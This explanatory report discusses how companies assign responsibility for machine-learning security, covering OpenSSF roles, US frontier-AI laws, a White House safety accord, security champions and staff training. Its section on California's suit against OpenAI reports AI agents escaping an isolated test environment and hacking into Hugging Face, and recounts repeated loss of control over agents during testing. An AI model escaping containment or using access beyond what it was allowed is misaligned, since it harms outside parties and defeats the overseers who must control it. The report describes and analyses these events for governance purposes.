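OpenSSF's guide of August 2025, which is neither a law nor a formal standard, divides the work among jobs. It describes the roles using invented characters, such as Dibby the Data Engineer. The table shows what some of these characters do and how many of the guide's nine stages each takes part in.

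| Role | Security work | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Product security engineer | Reviews designs, runs security assessments and gets protections into product plans | 9 |
| ML engineer | Packages, deploys, retrains and monitors models | 6 |
| Data scientist | Builds models, with tools that point out insecure data sources | 2 |
| Test engineer | Tests the software and the model's varying outputs | 2 |
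| Infrastructure engineer | Maintains the systems that teams use to build and deploy | 2 |
| Data engineer | Keeps data reliable, consistent and secure | 1 |
| Security governance lead | Defines what is "secure enough" | 0 |
| Cloud platform administrator | Sets up and secures rented infrastructure | 0 |

The scheme relies heavily on the product security engineer. OpenSSF argues that data scientists and AI engineers know much less about security on average than traditional software developers, citing a 2024 survey on secure software education. The data scientist it describes wants tools that build in protection "without needing to become a security expert". This is realistic, given the interview findings, but the scheme offers little guidance to a company without a product security engineer.

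The table in OpenSSF's guide assigns the data engineer to only one stage. When the bank retrains its model on new data, the table lists only the security engineer and the ML engineer, although the guide includes data poisoning among the threats at that point. The data engineer might still take part in practice, because the guide describes retraining as a repeat of earlier stages. But a company that copied the table into its job descriptions could leave retraining without the person most likely to recognise a suspicious record.

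The advice accompanying the table is often more useful than the table itself. OpenSSF recommends giving each data source a trust level, keeping low-trust data separate, and sending it for further checks before use. It also recommends involving subject experts, because an unusual record may be genuine. The bank would therefore trust the broker's file less than its own repayment records, and might ask a lending specialist about the perfect repayment histories. But OpenSSF refers only to "the appropriate line of escalation" and does not say who has authority to reject a file.

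In one place, OpenSSF says that the person responsible for a training pipeline's security testing should sign the pipeline before it goes into use. A missing signature would show that nobody had accepted the job, which is harder to see in a table of roles.

### Rules for frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws for companies that train the most powerful models. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Training a bank's credit-scoring model takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so these laws would not apply to it.

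California's law came first. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI legislation, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and which "internal governance practices" put all this into effect. The law does not specify what those practices are or who runs them.

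An earlier version of New York's frontier AI law required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance, according to a summary in the National Law Review. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that replaced it with a version much closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The framework requirements in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer mention senior personnel. Developers must give the state three contacts to receive inquiries from government bodies, but a lawyer who doesn't work with the models could do that job.

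The law still gives a company's internal assignments some legal force. New York can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer whose framework said that a named executive approves every release would therefore have to make sure this happened, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

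From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum fines match New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law.

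The word "empowerment" matters because people who find serious flaws may lack the authority to get them fixed, which was true of some of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed. An auditor who asked only whether the company had a head of safety would miss this problem.

The federal government has taken a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

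- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks these controls and sees that problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

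| | California | New York | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Signed September 2026 |
| Roles inside the company | "Internal governance practices" | The same, plus contacts for the state | The same, plus an audit of senior staff's roles and powers | Internal team and board committee |
| External audit | No | No | Every year | Yes, with no date for completion |
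| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None in the published commitments |
| Binding | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The accord assigns more internal roles than any of the three laws, but a company could ignore it without breaking any law. President Trump called it "morally binding". Companies may keep their word because six competitors made the same promise in public and a missed deadline would be easy to notice. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect a weak team or a superficial audit.

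### Where safety and security duties differ

In these laws, safety means preventing a model from causing great harm, whether or not anyone attacked it. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a model helping someone with a biological weapon. Many attacks on models harm only the company or people whose information is in its data.

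The state laws cover a small part of model security. The frameworks they require must address stolen or altered weights, but the required topics do not include inversion, evasion or prompt injection. Weight theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer could lose its most valuable model to a competitor without having to report the theft under these provisions. Article 15 of the AI Act, by contrast, lists attacks on models and applies to systems far too small to cause a catastrophe.

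The two duties can also require different people. A biologist may be the best judge of whether a model gives dangerous advice, but protecting the weights requires someone who understands access control. A company that met the accord's deadline by forming a safety team might still have no one testing for poisoning.

Safety and security overlap when a model behaves like an attacker. In the accord, the companies agreed to controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. If a model escapes its test environment and enters another company's systems, that is a safety failure at the company that made the model and a security breach at the company it enters. It is also partly an ordinary IT failure, because someone had to build and monitor the test environment.

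### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. According to the state's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It also alleges that the company misled the public about how safely it worked.

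Both of the state's claims rest on general law. One uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other treats the testing as a public nuisance, which means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

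The penalties could be small. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, at $2,500 per violation, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements, so the total might be much higher. An order to change how it tests its models, or to give up profits, would probably matter more to OpenAI.

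OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. If other laboratories had the same problem, that could support the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable, but it could also suggest that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. No court has ruled on either claim.

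The suit is against OpenAI, and Bonta blames the company's "internal culture" rather than a particular employee. But the outcome may depend on what individuals knew and did. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping before the attack. Ignoring a sign suggests that someone saw it and did not act, while missing it could mean that nobody had the job of looking. A company may be liable in both cases, but it would need to fix different problems.

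### Whether the law should name someone

Companies differ so much that a law naming one job title would fit many of them badly. As the executive surveys showed, large companies seldom make the CISO accountable for AI governance, and many organisations have no CISO. Placing the duty on the company also means that the fine falls on the party with the money and authority. If the law named the head of model security, a company could give the title to someone with no budget and blame that person after an attack.

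Naming one person as responsible can also make everyone else less careful. Lee, Gao and colleagues interviewed some practitioners who ignored privacy in their own work because someone else was responsible for it. Similarly, a bank's data engineers might stop looking for poisoned records if a specialist were in charge of model security.

Practitioners hear about a company's legal duty only if somebody inside passes it on. The interviewees who told Mink and colleagues that security was nobody's job, or somebody else's, could work for a company with a clear legal duty and never hear of it. The duty would still allow a state to punish the company after an attack. The threat of punishment might make executives appoint someone, but only if they knew that models can be attacked without a break-in.

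Some existing laws already assign security or privacy duties to specific roles. New York's financial regulator, which will also enforce the RAISE Act's rules and can write new ones, already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to designate a CISO. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act makes a financial company's management body ultimately responsible for IT risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge up to date. The GDPR requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and many of the privacy interviewees had specialists to consult. Their access to specialists is only weak evidence for naming a role, because the GDPR also brought large fines, and most respondents to Boenisch and colleagues' survey said the GDPR had not changed their ML security practices.

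A law can also require companies to record who does each task without specifying job titles, as Article 17 of the AI Act partly does. This seems better than either naming a CISO or leaving the matter to the company. It works for both a large bank and a start-up where one engineer does everything, and it lets a data scientist look up who is responsible. However, a company could write "the data team is responsible for data quality" and leave staff believing that this covers data poisoning. To prevent this, the record would have to list attacks as specifically as Article 15 does, and someone would have to check that the people named know their duties and have the authority to carry them out.

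Illinois will require a check of this kind, but only at a few very large developers and mainly for catastrophic risks. The audit reports published there could show whether examining senior staff's powers leads companies to change those powers. From December 2027, the bank's scoring model will fall under the more detailed European list of attacks. But the AI Act lets most providers of Annex III systems, including credit-scoring models, assess their own compliance, so the people who wrote the bank's accountability framework could also be the ones who decide whether it is clear enough.

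## Assigning responsibility and training staff

A bank could assign responsibility for protecting its scoring model in four main ways. One is to rely on security champions, members of a development team who promote security within the team alongside their main job.

| Arrangement | What it solves | How it tends to fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ML team secures its own models | The people who can change a model look after it | The team overlooks attacks it does not know and drops security work near a deadline | Time in every project |
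| The central security team does it | One team watches the whole company and already handles break-ins | Analysts who do not understand models check only servers and logins | ML training for a few analysts |
| A dedicated specialist or group does it | Somebody knows the attacks and can test for them | There are too few specialists for the number of models, and others leave everything to them | Salaries of scarce experts |
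| Champions sit in ML teams, with specialists behind them | Each team has someone who knows when to call a specialist | Champions get the title without the time, training or authority | Part of each champion's week, plus at least one specialist |

No study seems to have compared the four for machine learning, so the evidence comes mostly from ordinary software teams.

### Teams that secure their own work

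Development teams can improve their security without an expert's help. In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues ran workshops for three teams, each at a different organisation. Each team had six hours of sessions over three months. One session was meant to motivate the developers, in another they worked out who might attack their product and how, and the rest were follow-up meetings. The workshops took 24 to 58 person-hours per team, plus about 15 hours of the facilitator's time.

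Team A realised that its customers competed with one another and might try to see each other's data, so it began checking user permissions. It also added a program that finds outside components with known flaws. Team B, which trained students for IT jobs and had almost no security experience, began using a list of threats when it reviewed code. Team C already had good security and made no changes that the researchers could identify, though its members talked about security more.

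A year later, Team A still used the component checker but had stopped its regular study of common flaws because it had no time to fix the flaws people found. Team B was giving every new group of students some security training. Nobody from Team C gave a second interview. Weir and colleagues conclude that the improvement lasts, but they had no comparison teams, their lead researcher also ran the workshops, and they recorded which techniques people used, not how many flaws remained in the software.

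An ML team might get less out of such workshops, because it can list only the attacks its members know. P15, the interviewee who believed that evasion required a break-in, would probably have left evasion out. A facilitator could easily prevent this by bringing a short list of attacks on models and the access each requires. The team would still need time to act on what it found, and Team A did not have that time.

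### Security teams and specialists

A central security team can help developers who have access to it. Mink and colleagues cite a survey of app developers in which involving security experts was a key factor in more frequent security updates, but fewer than a quarter of those developers had access to such experts.

Some security teams mainly object to developers' work rather than help with it. In a study by Weir and colleagues, members of one development team described a security team that had to approve products but gave developers no guidance and kept details of past incidents confidential. Beckers, Martin and Ozmore, in *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions*, quote a product manager who compared security staff to "helicopter parents" because they flew in, objected to everything and flew off. Security analysts may also not know which problems to look for in ML products. For companies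 that cannot afford a specialist, Mink and colleagues suggest that someone on the security team learn enough about ML to handle simple measures, such as removing sensitive records from training data.

A dedicated specialist could do much more, but there is hardly any evidence on how well this works. Many of the largest companies now have a head of AI security, usually with other duties, and nobody has measured whether their models are safer. Some of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed found serious flaws that their organisations refused to fix, so a bank that hired a specialist would also have to decide whether that person could delay a release.

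### Where the evidence on champions comes from

The idea of a champion is older than software security. Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021), in *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*, trace it to the view in innovation research that a radical new idea needs an enthusiast to push it through. Software teams have had champions for usability, new Java language features, security and privacy. Mink and colleagues proposed extending the idea to ML teams but did not test it there.

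They write that champions have been "proven effective" at improving security and privacy culture in software engineering, which is a stronger claim than their two sources support. One is an interview study with software security auditors. In the other, Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 12 privacy champions in 2020 about their own work. The champions said that informal discussions, management support and good documentation helped, while shaming or punishing developers did not. This advice is useful, but champions may overestimate their own influence, and the researchers did not compare the champions' teams with teams that had no champion.

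There are good reasons to expect champions to help. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on combining development, security and operations, reports that programmers are less likely to see a champion as an outsider who delays their work. In *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), practitioners describe the champion as the security team's direct contact among the developers. At the bank, such a contact might have closed the gap that P08 described between the ML and security teams.

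A more direct test had disappointing results. Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed a large e-commerce company that appointed champions in five development teams. They scored each team's security practices and held 15 interviews. All five teams had champions but differed widely in how many secure practices they adopted, so appointing a champion cannot by itself explain why some did better. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment but agreed that the company's security experts and management gave them too little support.

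Other companies have had similar trouble. OWASP's *Security Champions*, an account of four years at a company with more than 15 development teams, reports that time and budget were the biggest early concerns. *Facilitating Security Champions in software projects*, based on a survey of 73 champions and 11 interviews at a large Norwegian software company, reports notable differences in what champions did and why. Companies that say they have champions may therefore have quite different arrangements.

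The format of a programme may also matter. *Enabling Security Champions* (Opdenbusch, 2025) describes a company whose champions met every two weeks, mostly to listen to speakers, and asked few questions. The company switched to small groups that worked on their own projects and reported to the others every four weeks. Opdenbusch recommends this format but gives no figures on whether the company's software became more secure.

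The UK Health Security Agency's development standard *Security champions* requires every delivery team to nominate at least one champion but does not expect that person to be a security expert. This is reasonable for ordinary software, because many developers already know about common flaws and how to fix them. Mink and colleagues point out that most of their interviewees lacked comparable knowledge of adversarial machine learning. A champion in an ML team would therefore need a specialist to consult, at least in the early years.

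For a company with dozens of models, champions backed by specialists still seem the best choice, mainly because the other arrangements lack either specialist knowledge or contact with the people who build the models. A start-up with two models would probably do better to make one engineer responsible and pay an outside specialist to test each model before release.

### What Mink and colleagues recommend

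Champions are one of five main recommendations that Mink and colleagues make to companies:

- Support champions in ML teams and, if the company can afford it, create an ML security role.
- State explicitly who is responsible for AML risks.
- Build checks for attacks on models into a secure development lifecycle.
- Give all ML practitioners a basic introduction to AML.
- Start with lightweight monitoring of models and add defences if the results call for them.

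A secure development lifecycle sets aside time for security at each stage, so a team doesn't have to find it just before a deadline. Mink and colleagues expect that it would also get people to discuss attacks in ordinary meetings and to see an insecure model as a poor one. However, developers have often resisted using these lifecycles. Weir and colleagues cite a survey of 46 developers who already specialised in secure software, of whom only 30% used one. In a later survey of 40 developers, only two did.

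Leaving routines alone does not work well either. In a study by Poller and colleagues, described by Weir and colleagues, consultants taught a team of about 15 developers about flaws in its product but did not advise it on changing how it worked. The pressure to add features soon took priority over security. A few fixed checks, such as one before training and one before release, might be a workable compromise for the bank.

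Mink and colleagues want basic exposure to teach data scientists enough to consider attacks while they build a model, without making them all experts. They recommend teaching defences as well as attacks. Real cases could help convince practitioners who find the subject futuristic. Attackers have impersonated victims in financial systems by fooling the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. Others have poisoned VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so that it classified harmless files as malicious.

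Some teams already do something close to adversarial testing. P05, a data scientist who worked on financial forecasts, told colleagues, "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model." The colleagues tried unusual inputs by hand, which would rarely uncover a sophisticated evasion attack. With a library such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the same team could run real attacks. Weir and colleagues cite a survey of about 50 developers in which the most important factor in adopting a security tool was seeing peers use it. A champion who demonstrated the library on the team's own model might therefore do more to get it adopted than an email from the security department.

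Mink and colleagues put monitoring first because, unlike many defences, it need not make a model less accurate. It also gives managers evidence of whether anyone is attacking. This order is only partly right for the bank. Monitoring could reveal a partner who sends a million queries, but it would show the invented people in the broker's file only after the bank had paid out the loans, if at all. The bank should therefore check the data it buys from the start. It would also have to protect the monitoring records, since applicants' queries contain their financial details.

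### Whether an expert makes everyone else careless

Mink and colleagues recommend an ML security role but warn against relying on it. They cite earlier research in which developers who had a designated security expert came to treat security as that expert's problem, and conclude that general developers have to share the work.

People also leave security to others when there is no expert. P17 and P11 left it to colleagues who might have known nothing about models.

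How a company divides the work probably matters more than whether it has a specialist. If the specialist checks the broker's file, the data engineer can stop checking it. If the data engineer does the check instead, and the specialist only designs it and inspects some of the results, the specialist will notice when the engineer skips it.

There is some evidence that the effects of shared work last longer than those of outside help. *Training Developers to Code Securely* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2024) contrasts Poller and colleagues' team, where the consultants' effect faded, with a software company whose senior managers led a security drive. Developers there had trouble applying their formal training at first, but improved by discussing security in their own projects every day. The comparison covers only two companies, which differed in more than who did the work.

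Champions can create the same problem on a smaller scale if the rest of the team sends them every question. The bank could track how many suspicious files and queries other staff report. A drop in these reports after the champions started would be a warning, although it could also mean there was less to report.

### Who does what at the bank

The table below assigns seven tasks for the credit-scoring model, each with one accountable person. A bank with different departments would have to adapt the table.

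| Task | Accountable | Does the work | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting bought-in data | Head of consumer lending | Data engineer, lending analyst | ML security specialist, privacy staff |
| Checking model files and software libraries | Head of ML | ML engineer | Security analyst |
| Adversarial testing | CISO | ML security specialist, data scientist | ML engineer |
| Limiting API queries | CISO | ML engineer | Lending department, ML security specialist |
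| Monitoring the running model | Head of ML | ML engineer, security analyst, lending analyst | Data scientist |
| Responding to incidents | CISO | Security analyst, ML engineer, data engineer | Legal and privacy staff, the broker |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Chief risk officer | ML security specialist, who describes the risk in writing | Head of consumer lending, CISO, head of ML |

The head of consumer lending is accountable for the broker's data because he or she can refuse to buy it. A data engineer could hardly reject a file that the lending department had already paid for. The CISO is accountable for adversarial testing because the head of ML, who has to release models on time, might be tempted to skip a test.

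Accepting the remaining risk is the hardest task to assign. The head of consumer lending gains from every additional loan and might accept too much risk, while the CISO gets the blame for attacks and might accept too little. The chief risk officer, who oversees all of the bank's risks, has less incentive to accept too much or too little. A company without a chief risk officer could give the decision to its chief executive.

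This scheme would have given the company two chances to detect the fraud. The data engineer and a lending analyst would have looked for groups of people with suspiciously similar histories and compared a sample of records with another source. If they had missed the invented people, a lending analyst who later noticed the cluster of bad loans would have had a reason to tell the security analyst. The security analyst could then have asked the data engineer where the training records came from. Neither step is certain to work, since real customers can also resemble one another.

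Staff also need tools for their tasks. The data engineer described in OpenSSF's guide often has no built-in way to confirm that a dataset is intact, detect tampering or trace where records came from. If a company made its data engineers responsible for vetting data without supplying such tools, the assignment would mainly determine who is blamed for bad data, because the engineers would have little means of finding it.

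Champions do not appear in the table because they have no task of their own. A champion, who might be the data scientist or the ML engineer, would remind colleagues of their tasks and call the specialist when something looked wrong.

### How much specialist time the bank would need

Suppose the bank has 40 models and wants a specialist to review each one four times a year, with each review taking three days. All the figures for the bank are invented.

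40 models × 4 reviews × 3 days = 480 days a year

At 220 working days per person, this review schedule would require about 2.2 full-time specialists, not counting time spent answering questions or dealing with attacks. A bank with one specialist could complete less than half of the reviews.

The bank could save time by reviewing only its most exposed models every quarter. OpenSSF lists six kinds of threat for a model in service, more than for any other stage apart from planning, so models that outsiders can query are sensible candidates. Those trained on bought-in data are too. If ten models met either condition and the other 30 had one review a year, the total would be:

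(10 × 4 + 30 × 1) × 3 days = 210 days a year

One specialist could do this but would have only ten days left for everything else. If champions collected the documents and ran standard tests before each review, and this saved the specialist a day each time, the 70 reviews would take 140 days, leaving 80 for incidents, training and urgent questions.

Champions also use paid working time. Secure Code Warrior, which sells secure-coding training, describes a programme at the software company Sage with more than 200 champions and assumes that each spends 3.5 hours a week, or 10% of their time, on building skills. For 200 champions, that is 700 hours a week, or 20 full-time jobs. At the same rate, eight champions at the bank would spend 176 working days a year on building skills. The bank could easily overlook this expense because it would not add a new salary to the budget.

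### What each job should be able to do

General awareness courses do not suit any role particularly well. Ryan and colleagues cite a comparison of two organisations in which developers, software architects and testers needed different security training. Roles also differ in how they approach privacy. *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams* (2024) reports that members of software teams had mostly taught themselves about privacy, and that most testers relied on legal or privacy experts. Developers tended to think of privacy as control over personal information, while product managers and security experts thought more about limiting its disclosure. After a single course, the two groups could wrongly believe that they meant the same thing by privacy.

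For the bank, training could be divided like this:

| Job | Should be able to | Suitable channel | Test of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Spot implausible groups of records and trace a file's origin | Practice on old files with a lending analyst | Find invented people in a test copy of a broker's file |
| Data scientist | Say which attacks apply to a model, and test for them | Workshop on the team's own model, then a specialist's review | Find and reduce a weakness planted in a practice model |
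| ML engineer | Verify a model file, limit queries and restore an earlier version | Work with a specialist on a real deployment | Stop a swapped file in a trial deployment |
| Security analyst | Tell an attempt to copy a model from normal use | Course on ML basics, then an exercise with the ML team | Pick out simulated theft among recorded queries |
| Executive | Decide whether to release a model with a known weakness | Briefing on real attacks, then a discussion of an invented case | Notice that a proposed release has no adversarial test |

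Most of these channels involve people's own work because practitioners seem to learn more that way. The champions in Tahaei and colleagues' study found code reviews and practical training more instructive than general awareness courses or training for new employees. In an experiment that Weir and colleagues cite, students learned more from a short code review by an expert than from a tool that pointed out flaws. A specialist's review of a model can therefore also teach the data scientist, provided they are present for it.

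The executive needs the least technical knowledge but has to know that someone may be able to attack the model without breaking into a server. Otherwise the executive might take a report that all servers are secure to mean that the model is secure too.

### Testing what people have learned

Many companies do no testing because they offer no training. In Ryan and colleagues' survey of 962 people who wrote code, 39.6% said they had been offered training in software security or privacy. Only 220 people, or 22.9% of respondents, described training in secure coding. Some of the others described ordinary IT courses, such as how to avoid phishing.

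Attendance would be a poor measure of learning even where training exists. One respondent's course consisted of reading a document about the company's commitment to security and signing it. At least five people did not or could not attend the training they had been offered, in one case "due to project pressures". Developers wrote more favourably about training that was relevant to their work (r = .50), but this does not show that they learned more from it. Six respondents mentioned Secure Code Warrior's exercises favourably, while another called them "mostly a waste of time" because they did not fit the team's work.

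Ryan and colleagues found no study that focused mainly on whether secure-coding training makes code more secure. The closest evidence comes from Build It, Break It, Fix It, a contest in which teams wrote software and then attacked one another's. Its organisers reported that having taken a related online course had a fairly large effect, but it was not statistically significant (p = .086). A later analysis of the contest concluded that security training had at most a small impact. Ryan and colleagues object that some contestants who had not taken the course may have learned secure coding elsewhere, which would hide the course's effect.

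In another laboratory study, the text reports that developers who had taken security classes did better, but the table gives a negative correlation (−.31), which would mean they did somewhat worse. Ryan and colleagues could not tell which was right.

A company can get better evidence about its own staff by giving them a realistic task a few months after the course, without mentioning security in the instructions, since developers do not always apply what they know. The bank could also train half of its ML teams first and give both halves the same task. With so few teams, only a large difference would be meaningful, but the comparison would still be more informative than a list of who attended.

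Such tests need tact. In Weir and colleagues' study, Team A had a colleague secretly add flaws to its code to see whether reviewers would catch them. The team stopped after someone who had made a genuine mistake was accused of planting it. The bank could avoid this by telling staff that tests will happen, using copies of its data and models, and reporting results by team instead of by person.

### Courses and exercises

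Most free training material is either about ordinary software or not a full course. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, offers a free, self-paced SAMM Fundamentals course, according to OWASP SAMM's *SAMM USER DAY 2026*. SAMM is a method for scoring a company's software security practices, which Sasse and colleagues used in their study of champions. The course would suit whoever runs the bank's champion programme, but it would not teach a data scientist to test for evasion. Ryan and colleagues found little research on the effects of training, so probably no one has measured whether the course leads to more secure software.

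Mink and colleagues recommend directing practitioners to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on models kept by the non-profit MITRE. It includes the Ant Group and VirusTotal cases, which a trainer could use in an executive briefing. In 2023 they noted that such catalogues did not clearly direct readers to defensive tools, so a data scientist would also need an introduction to a tool such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The bank could choose CompTIA's SecAI+ certificate for the security analyst.

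Universities have also produced exercises, including Kakkad and colleagues' hacking contest. The evaluation of Weir and colleagues' workshops was more useful than the contest's because the researchers followed up after a year, but the workshops did not cover attacks on models.

A company can also build its own exercise. Ryan and colleagues describe an internal capture-the-flag contest at the file-storage company Dropbox, which seemed to make developers less overconfident about security and more comfortable with the security team. The bank could hold a similar contest using a copy of its scoring model, with data scientists and security analysts on mixed teams so that they meet before a real attack.
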